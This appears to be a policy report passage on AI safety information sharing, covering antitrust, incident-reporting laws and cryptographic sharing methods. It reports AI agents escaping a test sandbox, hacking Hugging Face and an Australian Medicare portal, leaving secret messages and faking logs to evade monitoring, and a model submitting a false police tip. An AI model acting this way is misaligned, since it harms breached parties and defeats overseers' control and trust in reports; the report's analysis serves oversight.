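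The loss matters less for frontier AI than it might seem, because the six Forum members would have struggled to fit within a 20% limit and there may not be three outside research efforts of the same quality. The agencies also kept a 2014 cybersecurity statement that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". An earlier Justice Department letter had cleared an exchange limited to physical and computer security. Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) notes that the companies in that exchange had to avoid discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation. The restriction on discussing future products is awkward for AI because a dangerous new capability is often part of one.

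Two statutes offer firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason when competitors sign a contract for joint research, including tests of experimental models and exchanges of research data. If the competitors notify the agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. The law would probably cover OpenAI and Anthropic designing tests together. It does not cover agreements to restrict products, or exchanges of sales and price data that the research doesn't need.

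The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from competition law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, or ways of defending against one, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption doesn't cover fixing prices, dividing markets or sharing future competitive plans. A jailbreak that defeats a security control has a reasonable chance of qualifying. An experiment showing that a model hides its intentions is less likely to qualify, because there may be no attacker and no computer system under threat.

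This law is also temporary. Congress let it lapse in October 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to the end of September 2026. Companies can rely on the exemption after that date only if Congress renews it again.

### A safe harbour for findings, or for a slowdown

Felstead wants Congress to copy the cybersecurity exemption for AI. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, described in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, would exempt exchanges of information and assistance intended to prevent or investigate "frontier model risk". The institute has also proposed letting the agencies ask a court to stop anti-competitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. The argument for such a law is that legal uncertainty can deter companies even from lawful exchanges. Anthropic has told the US government that clearer rules would help determine whether and how laboratories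 can work together on safety standards.

The companies' lawyers may well be cautious, but there is little public evidence that competition law has stopped any exchanges, and a company that would rather not share has an incentive to blame the law. The six Forum members have been sharing since 2025 under an agreement their lawyers helped to design. Felstead himself thinks most safety collaborations would survive a legal challenge.

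In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for a waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Later accounts disagree about how broad an exemption the companies wanted. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for safety measures, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

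Officials from both parties were sceptical. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Critics outside government were harsher. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

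They have good reason to worry, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it, as aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*. Suppose three large developers agree that every new model needs a six-month test costing $50 million. The test may be sensible, but it will hurt a small competitor far more than it hurts them. The agreement can work as a barrier even if they defend it honestly by pointing to real dangers. Several of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, and one mentioned a long history of industries setting anti-competitive standards in the name of safety.

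Telling a rival about a jailbreak raises little competition concern, because information about a flaw helps the recipient compete and would also help a newcomer if the members of the exchange let it join. Competition is at greater risk if members promise each other what they will release and when, or keep useful warnings from companies outside the group. A safe harbour could cover technical findings while leaving promises about releases subject to ordinary competition law. It could also require members to admit any developer that meets published security standards, so that they can't use the exchange to shut out a competitor.

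Guidance from the agencies would be quicker than legislation, and most of the Chamber's experts preferred it. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, and by September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. But guidance doesn't bind judges or private plaintiffs. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the owner of Grok, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver. The suit is about the alleged slowdown rather than the exchange of findings, but it may still make lawyers more nervous about both.

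The Forum's members could reduce that uncertainty now by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells companies whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The head of the antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, has already offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. The department publishes both the requests and its letters, except for material it agrees to keep confidential, so outsiders would finally get a detailed description of the exchange.

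## Reports owed to governments and sharing between governments

Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to tell each other, whereas a government can compel a company to report. But others benefit only if the authority passes on what it learns, and the new AI laws do much less to ensure this than to make companies report. Most of these laws also focus on incidents, so a company that finds a dangerous weakness before anything goes wrong may not have to report it.

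### California's two deadlines

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required incident reports from any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the report gives the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company can amend the report later.

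The full act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury resulting from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law uses that term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

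SB 53 requires a company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require somebody to have suffered harm already, so the deadline can apply before any harm has occurred only for the fourth kind. If thieves stole a model's weights and threatened to use them against a hospital's computers, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt, though other laws might.

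### Who sees the reports in California

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, for confidential reports from companies and the public. The office or the Attorney General may send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. These recipients don't include rival developers, foreign governments or the organisation that a model has attacked. Nobody can obtain a report through a public-records request.

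Other developers will have to rely on an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. California has not yet published one, and its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. If a company reports an incident later that month, the public may have to wait until January 2028 to read about it. Because there are so few frontier developers, details could identify the one involved, so the office may be able to publish little beyond the number of incidents.

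Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must separately send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to a report of research findings, because a company may have to send one even when nothing has gone wrong. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said companies would send the summaries confidentially, replacing the bill's earlier requirement to report them publicly.

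That change protects information about unreleased models, but it also leaves the office with no obvious way to share the summaries. The clause on passing reports to other parts of government covers incident reports and reports from employees but doesn't mention risk summaries. The annual public summary covers only incidents. A company could therefore tell California that its monitoring of internal agents is weak without any other developer finding out.

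### The EU's rules and New York's

Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for the initial report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Most frontier developers signed the code's safety chapter, though Meta refused.

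Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as having broad power to write and enforce rules. Reports will be due within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has also passed an incident reporting law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two states' laws.

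| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement by the Commission since August 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models built or operated in New York |
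| Trigger | Injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Safety incidents, with some key definitions now matching California's |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
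| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Depends partly on the department's rules |
| Permitted onward sharing | Other parts of state government and the federal government | National authorities, and foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement | Depends partly on the department's rules |

*Duties to report AI incidents to an authority.*

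The EU asks companies for more information before an incident than California does. A company that signed the EU's code of practice gives the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the market. It must also publish a summary of the report if others need one to assess or reduce the risks. The EU can also share confidential material with foreign regulators, which California's SB 53 doesn't provide for.

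The state laws could also produce fewer reports over time. California may let companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, even if that rule sends no report to California, and Davis Polk describes a similar option in New York. No federal law currently requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), so companies do not yet have a federal rule to follow instead.

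### A cyberattack that California did not have to hear about

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated network. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting this network to the outside, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

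A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out two of the four categories of reportable incident, and the damage was far from catastrophic, which rules out a third. The law excludes evaluations only from the fourth category, deception, and only when the test was designed to elicit it, so KQED overstates the exclusion in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

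OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did this to evade OpenAI's monitoring, their behaviour could meet most of the fourth definition. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the state evidently did not think it qualified. But companies first decide for themselves whether to report, so a definition this open to argument is a poor way to learn about models that deceive their developers.

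The public learned about the attack by other means. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had publicly connected it to its own test, and later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises that reconstruction, which identified two flaws in the software Hugging Face used to process datasets. Other platforms could check for the same flaws. OpenAI also published an account and let outside investigators in, but under limits it set. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), OpenAI wrote to two members of Congress in September but did not give them its logs of the incident.

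California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, learned more by investigating. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time the state sued in November, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. If the two counts use the same definition, OpenAI had publicly reported at most about a third of the incidents. The allegations remain unproven, and losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean it successfully attacked anyone.

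The lawsuit also gave other developers useful details. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until people intervened. Engineers at other companies can check whether their own alarms also stop a run. However, a company whose answers to an investigator appear in a lawsuit may volunteer less next time.

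### Two late disclosures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

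No AI reporting law clearly required OpenAI to warn Australia sooner. SB 53 would treat the breach as a loss of control, which must be reported only if it kills or injures someone. New York's law had not taken effect. Ordinary data-breach laws tend to require a report from the organisation whose systems were breached, but that organisation can't report a breach it doesn't know about.

The EU's code comes closest, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But this breach happened in Australia, and the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it stopped applying once the agent was loose on the internet. OpenAI could answer that it never meant to test the agent there. Even if the Commission won, the report would have gone to the Commission, and Australia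 would have had to wait for it to be passed on.

In the other case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Again, no AI law seems to have required a report, because the tip did not cause the kind of harm that SB 53 or the EU's rules require. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

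A shorter deadline alone might not have helped in either case, because the deadline runs from when a company discovers the incident. If an agent breaks into a website on 1 June and its developer notices on 20 August, a 15-day limit gives the developer until 4 September, so the developer can meet the deadline even if the victim hears three months late. To prevent this, a law would also have to require companies to check what their agents have been doing, or set the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed.

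SB 53 lists who may receive reports from California. Even if the law had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had reported it on time, the state could have forwarded the report to the federal government but would have had no express power to tell Australia. The simplest remedy would be a duty to notify the victim directly, which would work across borders without any authority passing on confidential reports.

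### Proposals to widen the duty

Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials in September to consider making loss-of-control incidents reportable, after critics argued that SB 53 set too high a bar for reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had called in August for the law to include more safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

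The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says they would expand incident reporting and make independent safety testing compulsory. They would also cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this is law yet. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar limit of 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

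*The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, takes most of its definitions of an incident from SB 53 but removes the requirement for death or injury from two of them. Any loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights would count. The Hugging Face attack would therefore qualify, and the Medicare breach probably would too if the agent used a large enough model.

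Wider definitions would also bring in many trivial reports. If the law covers every agent that opens a web page against instructions, officials may miss a report of one attacking a hospital. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information by urgency among the choices that will shape the law's effect for years. For example, companies could report any unauthorised access to somebody else's system within 48 hours and submit a monthly list of escapes that affected only their own computers. Researchers could learn from patterns in that list even if no single entry was alarming.

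### Should voluntary sharing trigger a report?

The Frontier Model Forum is wary of broad reporting duties. It warns that companies will hold back if sharing a finding can trigger a report, which is one reason it wants to keep sharing and reporting separate. It thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and early signs of trouble, and that vague definitions would overwhelm officials with reports.

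It also warns against deadlines that leave too little time to find the cause of an incident. This is a weak objection to SB 53, which requires a short description that a company could write in 48 hours and amend later.

The argument that reporting duties would make companies hold back is more convincing. In the invented example of the company with the coding agent and the failed tampering monitor, nothing has gone wrong outside the company. If describing the monitor to another developer required the company to file a report with the state, its lawyers would probably tell it to stay quiet, and the other developer might repeat the failed experiment.

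But a shield for voluntary sharing could also hide serious findings. Suppose the agent had tampered with a customer's software and disabled a safety alarm. If the company could avoid having to report this by first telling five rivals in confidence, it could use the exchange to keep the incident from the government and the customer. The Frontier Model Forum would not make the report instead, because it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", according to slides it presented in May 2026. OpenAI's public count of incidents also differed from the number it gave investigators, which is another reason to doubt that companies will volunteer everything important.

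A law can avoid both problems by making the event itself trigger the duty to report. Telling a rival about the event would then neither create nor remove that duty. The state would not receive a report of the failed monitor, but it would receive one of the disabled alarm, whether or not the Forum had heard about it. This seems compatible with most of what the Forum asks for, since its stated worry is that sharing alone could trigger a duty to report.

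A warning from a rival may lead a company to search its records and discover an incident, which starts the legal deadline for reporting it. If the deadline runs only from actual discovery, a company might prefer not to hear the warning. Running it from when a careful company would have discovered the incident removes that incentive, because ignoring a warning would no longer delay the deadline.

### What government AI institutes can tell each other

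Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models and study their risks. In November 2024 they formed an international network, whose members agreed to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate". The British and American institutes had the most to share because they are close to frontier developers and had tested models before release. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

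*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) tries to define what "as appropriate" should mean for the two institutes. Before sharing useful information, an institute would ask whether the information may be sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute would share it with the whole network by default. If either answer is unclear, it would decide case by case. If either is clearly yes, it would usually keep the information out of the network for now, but might still give it to a trusted ally.

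Definitions of an AI incident belong in the default group, along with testing standards and software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform. Model weights and detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies belong in the high-trust group. Pre-release test results also belong there until the model is released, since a leak could help the developer's competitors. Once the model is on sale, the results move to the case-by-case group, because the details may still embarrass or harm the developer.

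In the tampering example, an institute could freely tell the others to test monitors on kinds of tampering the monitors haven't seen. It would have to think harder before sending the exact test tasks, which might help someone train an agent to cheat. It would keep the results for an unreleased agent to itself or share them with one close ally.

The proposal is cautious partly because these institutes depend on companies for access. A company that finds its secrets circulating among ten governments can stop co-operating, unless the law compels it to continue. Thurnherr acknowledges that the balance would change if the institutes gained powers to compel co-operation. The drawback of this caution is that the default group contains mostly methods for finding dangers, while much of the information about the dangers themselves falls into the other two groups. The categories are also broad, and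 Thurnherr suggests splitting them further. A short warning that a type of safeguard has failed could often go to everyone even if the full test report could not.

The network's published work has mostly stayed within these limits. Its first joint test, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download, and covered academic knowledge, false answers and performance in different languages. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The aim was largely to find out why institutes running similar tests get different results, which is useful but reveals few company secrets. At the end of 2025, the network took a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation.

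The most sensitive sharing that has become public was between two governments. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release and then published reports, much as Thurnherr's high-trust group would allow. Outsiders can't see what the institutes exchange in private, so the institutes may share more than their published work shows.

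The framework is less useful for incidents like the Medicare breach. It mainly covers the benefits and risks of sharing for the institute that holds the information. But a country whose systems an agent has broken into needs to know, even if the details embarrass the developer. Australia has belonged to the network since it began, yet it did not learn of the breach until September. Institutes can share only what they know, and OpenAI was not required to tell any of them about the breach.

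## Finding overlaps and joint results without revealing the data

A rival company or a government institute normally has to see a finding to use it, and the owner often objects to showing it. A trusted intermediary such as MITRE can compare everyone's records, but it has to read them all. Cryptographers have developed ways for organisations to calculate an answer from their combined secret data while each learns little more than the answer.

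Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties work out a joint result, such as a total, from numbers that each keeps secret. With federated learning, they can train a shared AI model while each keeps its own data.

### Why swapping hashes fails

Suppose two AI companies each keep a private list of failed safety projects and want to know which projects appear on both. The obvious method is to hash every entry, swap the resulting strings and look for matches. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, always the same one for the same text, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one.

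But a rival can recover an entry without running the function backwards, by hashing guesses and checking whether any result is on the list. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic published some papers on cryptography, someone with advance knowledge of one of them posted a hash of its title, which was 16 words of dense mathematical language. A security researcher, Michael Debono, soon posted the full title, and The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) confirmed that the hashes matched. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that a security researcher had guessed the title with the help of AI models, according to the Turkish report *Anthropic makalesi kripto dünyasını ikiye böldü*. The Block names the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi as the person who posted the hash, while Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*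 names Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano.

Entries in a research register would be much easier to guess, especially if companies choose them from fixed lists. With 20 types of risk, 30 methods and 10 kinds of model, there are only 6,000 possible entries, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second. The companies could add a secret phrase to every entry before hashing it, which would stop outsiders from guessing. But both companies need the same phrase for their hashes to match, so each could still guess the other's entries.

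### Matching entries with two secret exponents

Private set intersection avoids this by having each company scramble the entries with its own secret. The classic version uses a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. It works because the two companies can apply their secrets in either order and get the same result.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Four cubed is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, so 4 becomes 18. *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020), which proposes a way to check whether a phone's owner had been near an infected person, describes the same procedure for any prime number.

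Companies A and B have agreed on a rule for turning entries into numbers. A's list contains 4 and 7, and B's contains 4 and 9. A chooses the secret exponent 3, and B chooses 5.

1. A raises its numbers to the power of 3 and sends B the results, 18 and 21.
2. B raises those to the power of 5 and returns 3 and 14 in the same order.
3. B raises its own numbers to the power of 5 and sends A the results, 12 and 8.
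4. A raises those to the power of 3 and gets 3 and 6.

| Entry | Owner | After the owner's exponent | After the other company's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | B | 12 | 3 |
| 7 | A | 21 | 14 |
| 9 | B | 8 | 6 |

*Private set intersection modulo 23, with secret exponents 3 and 5.*

A now has a 3 from each list. An entry on both lists gives the same number, because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5, or 5 and then 3, gives its 15th power. A's own 3 came from entry 4, so B must hold entry 4 too. The 6 matches nothing, so A learns that B has one other entry but not which one.

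In this version B learns only how many entries A has. A can send the doubly scrambled values back so that B can find the matches too, but B has to trust A to send them. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) points out that an eavesdropper on the two-way version could count the matches, so the companies should also encrypt their messages.

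Numbers this small give no real protection. A knows that B turned 4 into 12, so it can try exponents in order and find the right one on the fifth attempt. It can then raise every possible entry to the power of 5 until it gets 8, which reveals the 9. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or points on an elliptic curve, to make such a search infeasible. They also assume that nobody has a shortcut. Specifically, *DP-PSI* (2022) assumes that someone who knows a starting value g and the results gᵃ and gᵇ, but neither exponent, cannot feasibly tell gᵃᵇ from a random value.

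### Different wording and fishing expeditions

Set intersection finds only exact matches, and researchers rarely describe the same idea in the same words. If one company wrote "small model trained to spot coding agents tampering with tests" and another wrote "lightweight classifier for reward hacking in software agents", the protocol would find no overlap.

If the lists hold 90% of existing work but matching detects only half of the true overlaps, a search finds 45% of existing work. An idea that had a 40% chance of being taken before the search then still has a 27% chance after an empty search.

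*Privacy-preserving record linkage* combines set intersection with a kind of hashing that tends to give similar records the same value. This can catch a misspelt name, but it may miss two summaries of the same experiment that share few words. Choosing terms from a fixed list avoids differences in wording, but two companies can both tick "monitoring", "small classifier" and "coding agent" for quite different experiments. The companies therefore need to discuss a match to find out whether their work overlaps, and they still need an agreement that covers the discussion.

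The harder problem is fishing, where a company enters ideas only to learn what its rival is doing. These entries can look identical to legitimate ones, because a team that wants to know whether a rival has tried its idea has to enter it before doing any work on it. With only 6,000 possible entries, a company could enter all of them and learn the rival's whole list. A cap of 50 entries every three months would stretch that to 30 years, but one entry is enough to check a rumour about an unannounced product.

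Many security proofs assume that the parties follow the protocol and don't misrepresent their inputs. *EsPRESSo* (2011) explains this standard "semi-honest" model. Other protocols withstand parties who break the rules, but they can't establish that an entry describes a real project. An auditor could check a sample of entries, but would have to read a few secrets to do so.

Sometimes the overlap itself is sensitive. *EsPRESSo* describes a version that reveals only the number of matches, which would be a sensible first step for two cautious companies. If two of their 40 projects match, they may decide not to negotiate, but 25 matches would probably justify the legal work. *DP-PSI* protects the matches themselves with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can confidently tell from the output whether a particular entry was on a list.

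### Adding up failures without showing them

Three laboratories want to know how many of their trials of a safeguard failed in total, but none wants to reveal its own number. They can compute the total by adding random masks to their numbers, chosen so that the masks cancel when the numbers are summed.

Each pair of laboratories privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 999. One adds it to its count and the other subtracts it. They all count modulo 1,000, so they add 1,000 to a result below zero and keep only the last three digits of any total. In this example, A and B share the number 640, B and C share 215, and C and A share 873.

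| Laboratory | Failed trials | Adds | Subtracts | Announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 640 | 873 | 774 |
| B | 12 | 215 | 640 | 587 |
| C | 5 | 873 | 215 | 663 |

*An invented example of a masked total.*

The three announced numbers add up to 2,024, so the total is 24. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. Someone who doesn't know A's masks learns nothing about A's count from the 774, because any count could have produced it.

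If B and C collude, they can subtract their own 12 and 5 from the total and learn that A had 7 failures. Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this, because they need only the total and their own figures. In a group of ten, nine members would have to collude to learn the tenth's figure, and eight would learn only the combined figure for the other two.

A change of membership can cause the same leak without collusion. If C drops out and the total falls from 24 to 19, A and B can infer that C had 5 failures, provided their own counts haven't changed. Adding noise to the total, as differential privacy does, can prevent this, but enough noise to hide a count of 5 would make a total of 24 nearly useless. Differential privacy works better with dozens of laboratories.

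Masked totals could correct the counts of successes and failures in an incomplete repository, though they would not show which ideas had failed or why. In the earlier example, they would show 20 successes and 60 failures where the repository listed 18 of each. Readers would still have to trust the counts, since a laboratory could change the total by entering 0 instead of 5 without raising suspicion.

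### Ten drug companies train one model

The largest trial of this kind of sharing was MELLODDY, a three-year drug industry project partly funded by the EU. Ten companies trained models to predict how small molecules would behave in laboratory tests, including whether they would be toxic. For the main predictions, they used about 100 million measurements on some 20 million compounds. The companies regarded these data as trade secrets and would not show them to each other.

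In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain how the project worked. They divided the model into a trunk that all the companies shared and a private "head" for each company, which turned the trunk's output into predictions for that company's own tests. They considered general-purpose secure computation and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, less practical for datasets this big.

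In each round of training, every company used its own data to calculate how the trunk should change. It masked this update and sent it to a central server, which added the ten updates together. The masks between pairs of companies cancelled in the sum, as in the example of the three laboratories. The companies also added a mask that the server didn't know, so the server couldn't read even the sum. They then removed that mask, updated the trunk and began the next round.

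The masks were necessary because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. An attacker who saw one company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether that company had trained on a particular compound, which might reveal what drug it was working on. With the masks, a member could still discover that somebody had used the compound, but not who. That protection weakens if a company joins or leaves partway through, so Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies do so only in groups. They rejected differential privacy because the noise it adds made the models too inaccurate. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* reports that the companies also refused to reveal which of their compounds resembled a rival's, which ruled out some standard ways of organising the data.

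All ten companies ended up with better models, according to the project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022). The gains were small. The shared model typically closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score when classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% when estimating how active they were. The companies' own models had started with classification scores between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, according to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, so a company at 0.70 would have moved to about 0.712. The range of molecules for which the model could make confident predictions grew by 10%, or 12% according to the review. Improvements were larger for tests of toxicity and of how the body processes a drug.

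Computing cost $1.189 million in the third year, which is little for ten drug companies. One pass through the data took 1.7 to 12.9 hours and a model needed about 20 passes, so training could take from a day and a half to almost eleven days. The organisational burden was probably worse. An outside firm audited the platform's security, and at least three companies had to review every later change to the code. Engineers had to help fix faults on systems they weren't allowed to log into, and a mistake at one company could create extra work for the other nine.

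Drug companies have continued to use the approach. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which gives other companies access to Lilly's models in return for training on their data. It also describes a five-company pilot on antibodies and similar drugs. Apheris' *Federated Learning* reports that five companies jointly trained a version of OpenFold3, a model of molecular structure, that did better than the public version or any company's own version. Apheris sells the software, so it has an interest in that result. But companies don't always need this much protection. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* reports that in another European project, eTRANSAFE, they shared drug safety information from more than 10,000 studies.

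Frontier developers could use federated learning to build a shared jailbreak detector, with each developer training it on attacks that its own users had attempted. If they could agree on what counts as an attack, they would have an advantage over the drug companies, whose tests differed so much that each company needed a private head. However, every developer would hold a copy of the detector and could use it to search for attacks that it misses.

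### Double-blind tests of AI models

The clearest real use in AI evaluation so far relied on secure hardware. When an outside tester sends secret questions to a developer's model, the developer can see them and perhaps train on them. The developer could send the tester its model instead, but would then risk the weights leaking.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial that hid both the model and the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running them together in a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps data hidden even from whoever operates the computer and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The enclave prevents the leak that would otherwise occur when one party's machine has to handle another party's secrets.

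OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a trial on DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own questions. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined, also a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the trial.

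The 2026 trial went further than one that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute, and described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The 2024 trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had secrets to protect. The 2026 trial involved real secrets, but it was a pilot with one of Google's smaller models. It also ran on Google's cloud, so the testers depended on the enclave to protect their questions from Google. Neither announcement gives the model's scores.

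Double-blind testing also has a drawback for safety, because DeepMind can't study any failures by the model unless the testers reveal some of the questions, which they then can't safely reuse. An enclave also can't replace the access that METR had at Anthropic, where it learned important facts by asking how staff had answered a survey.

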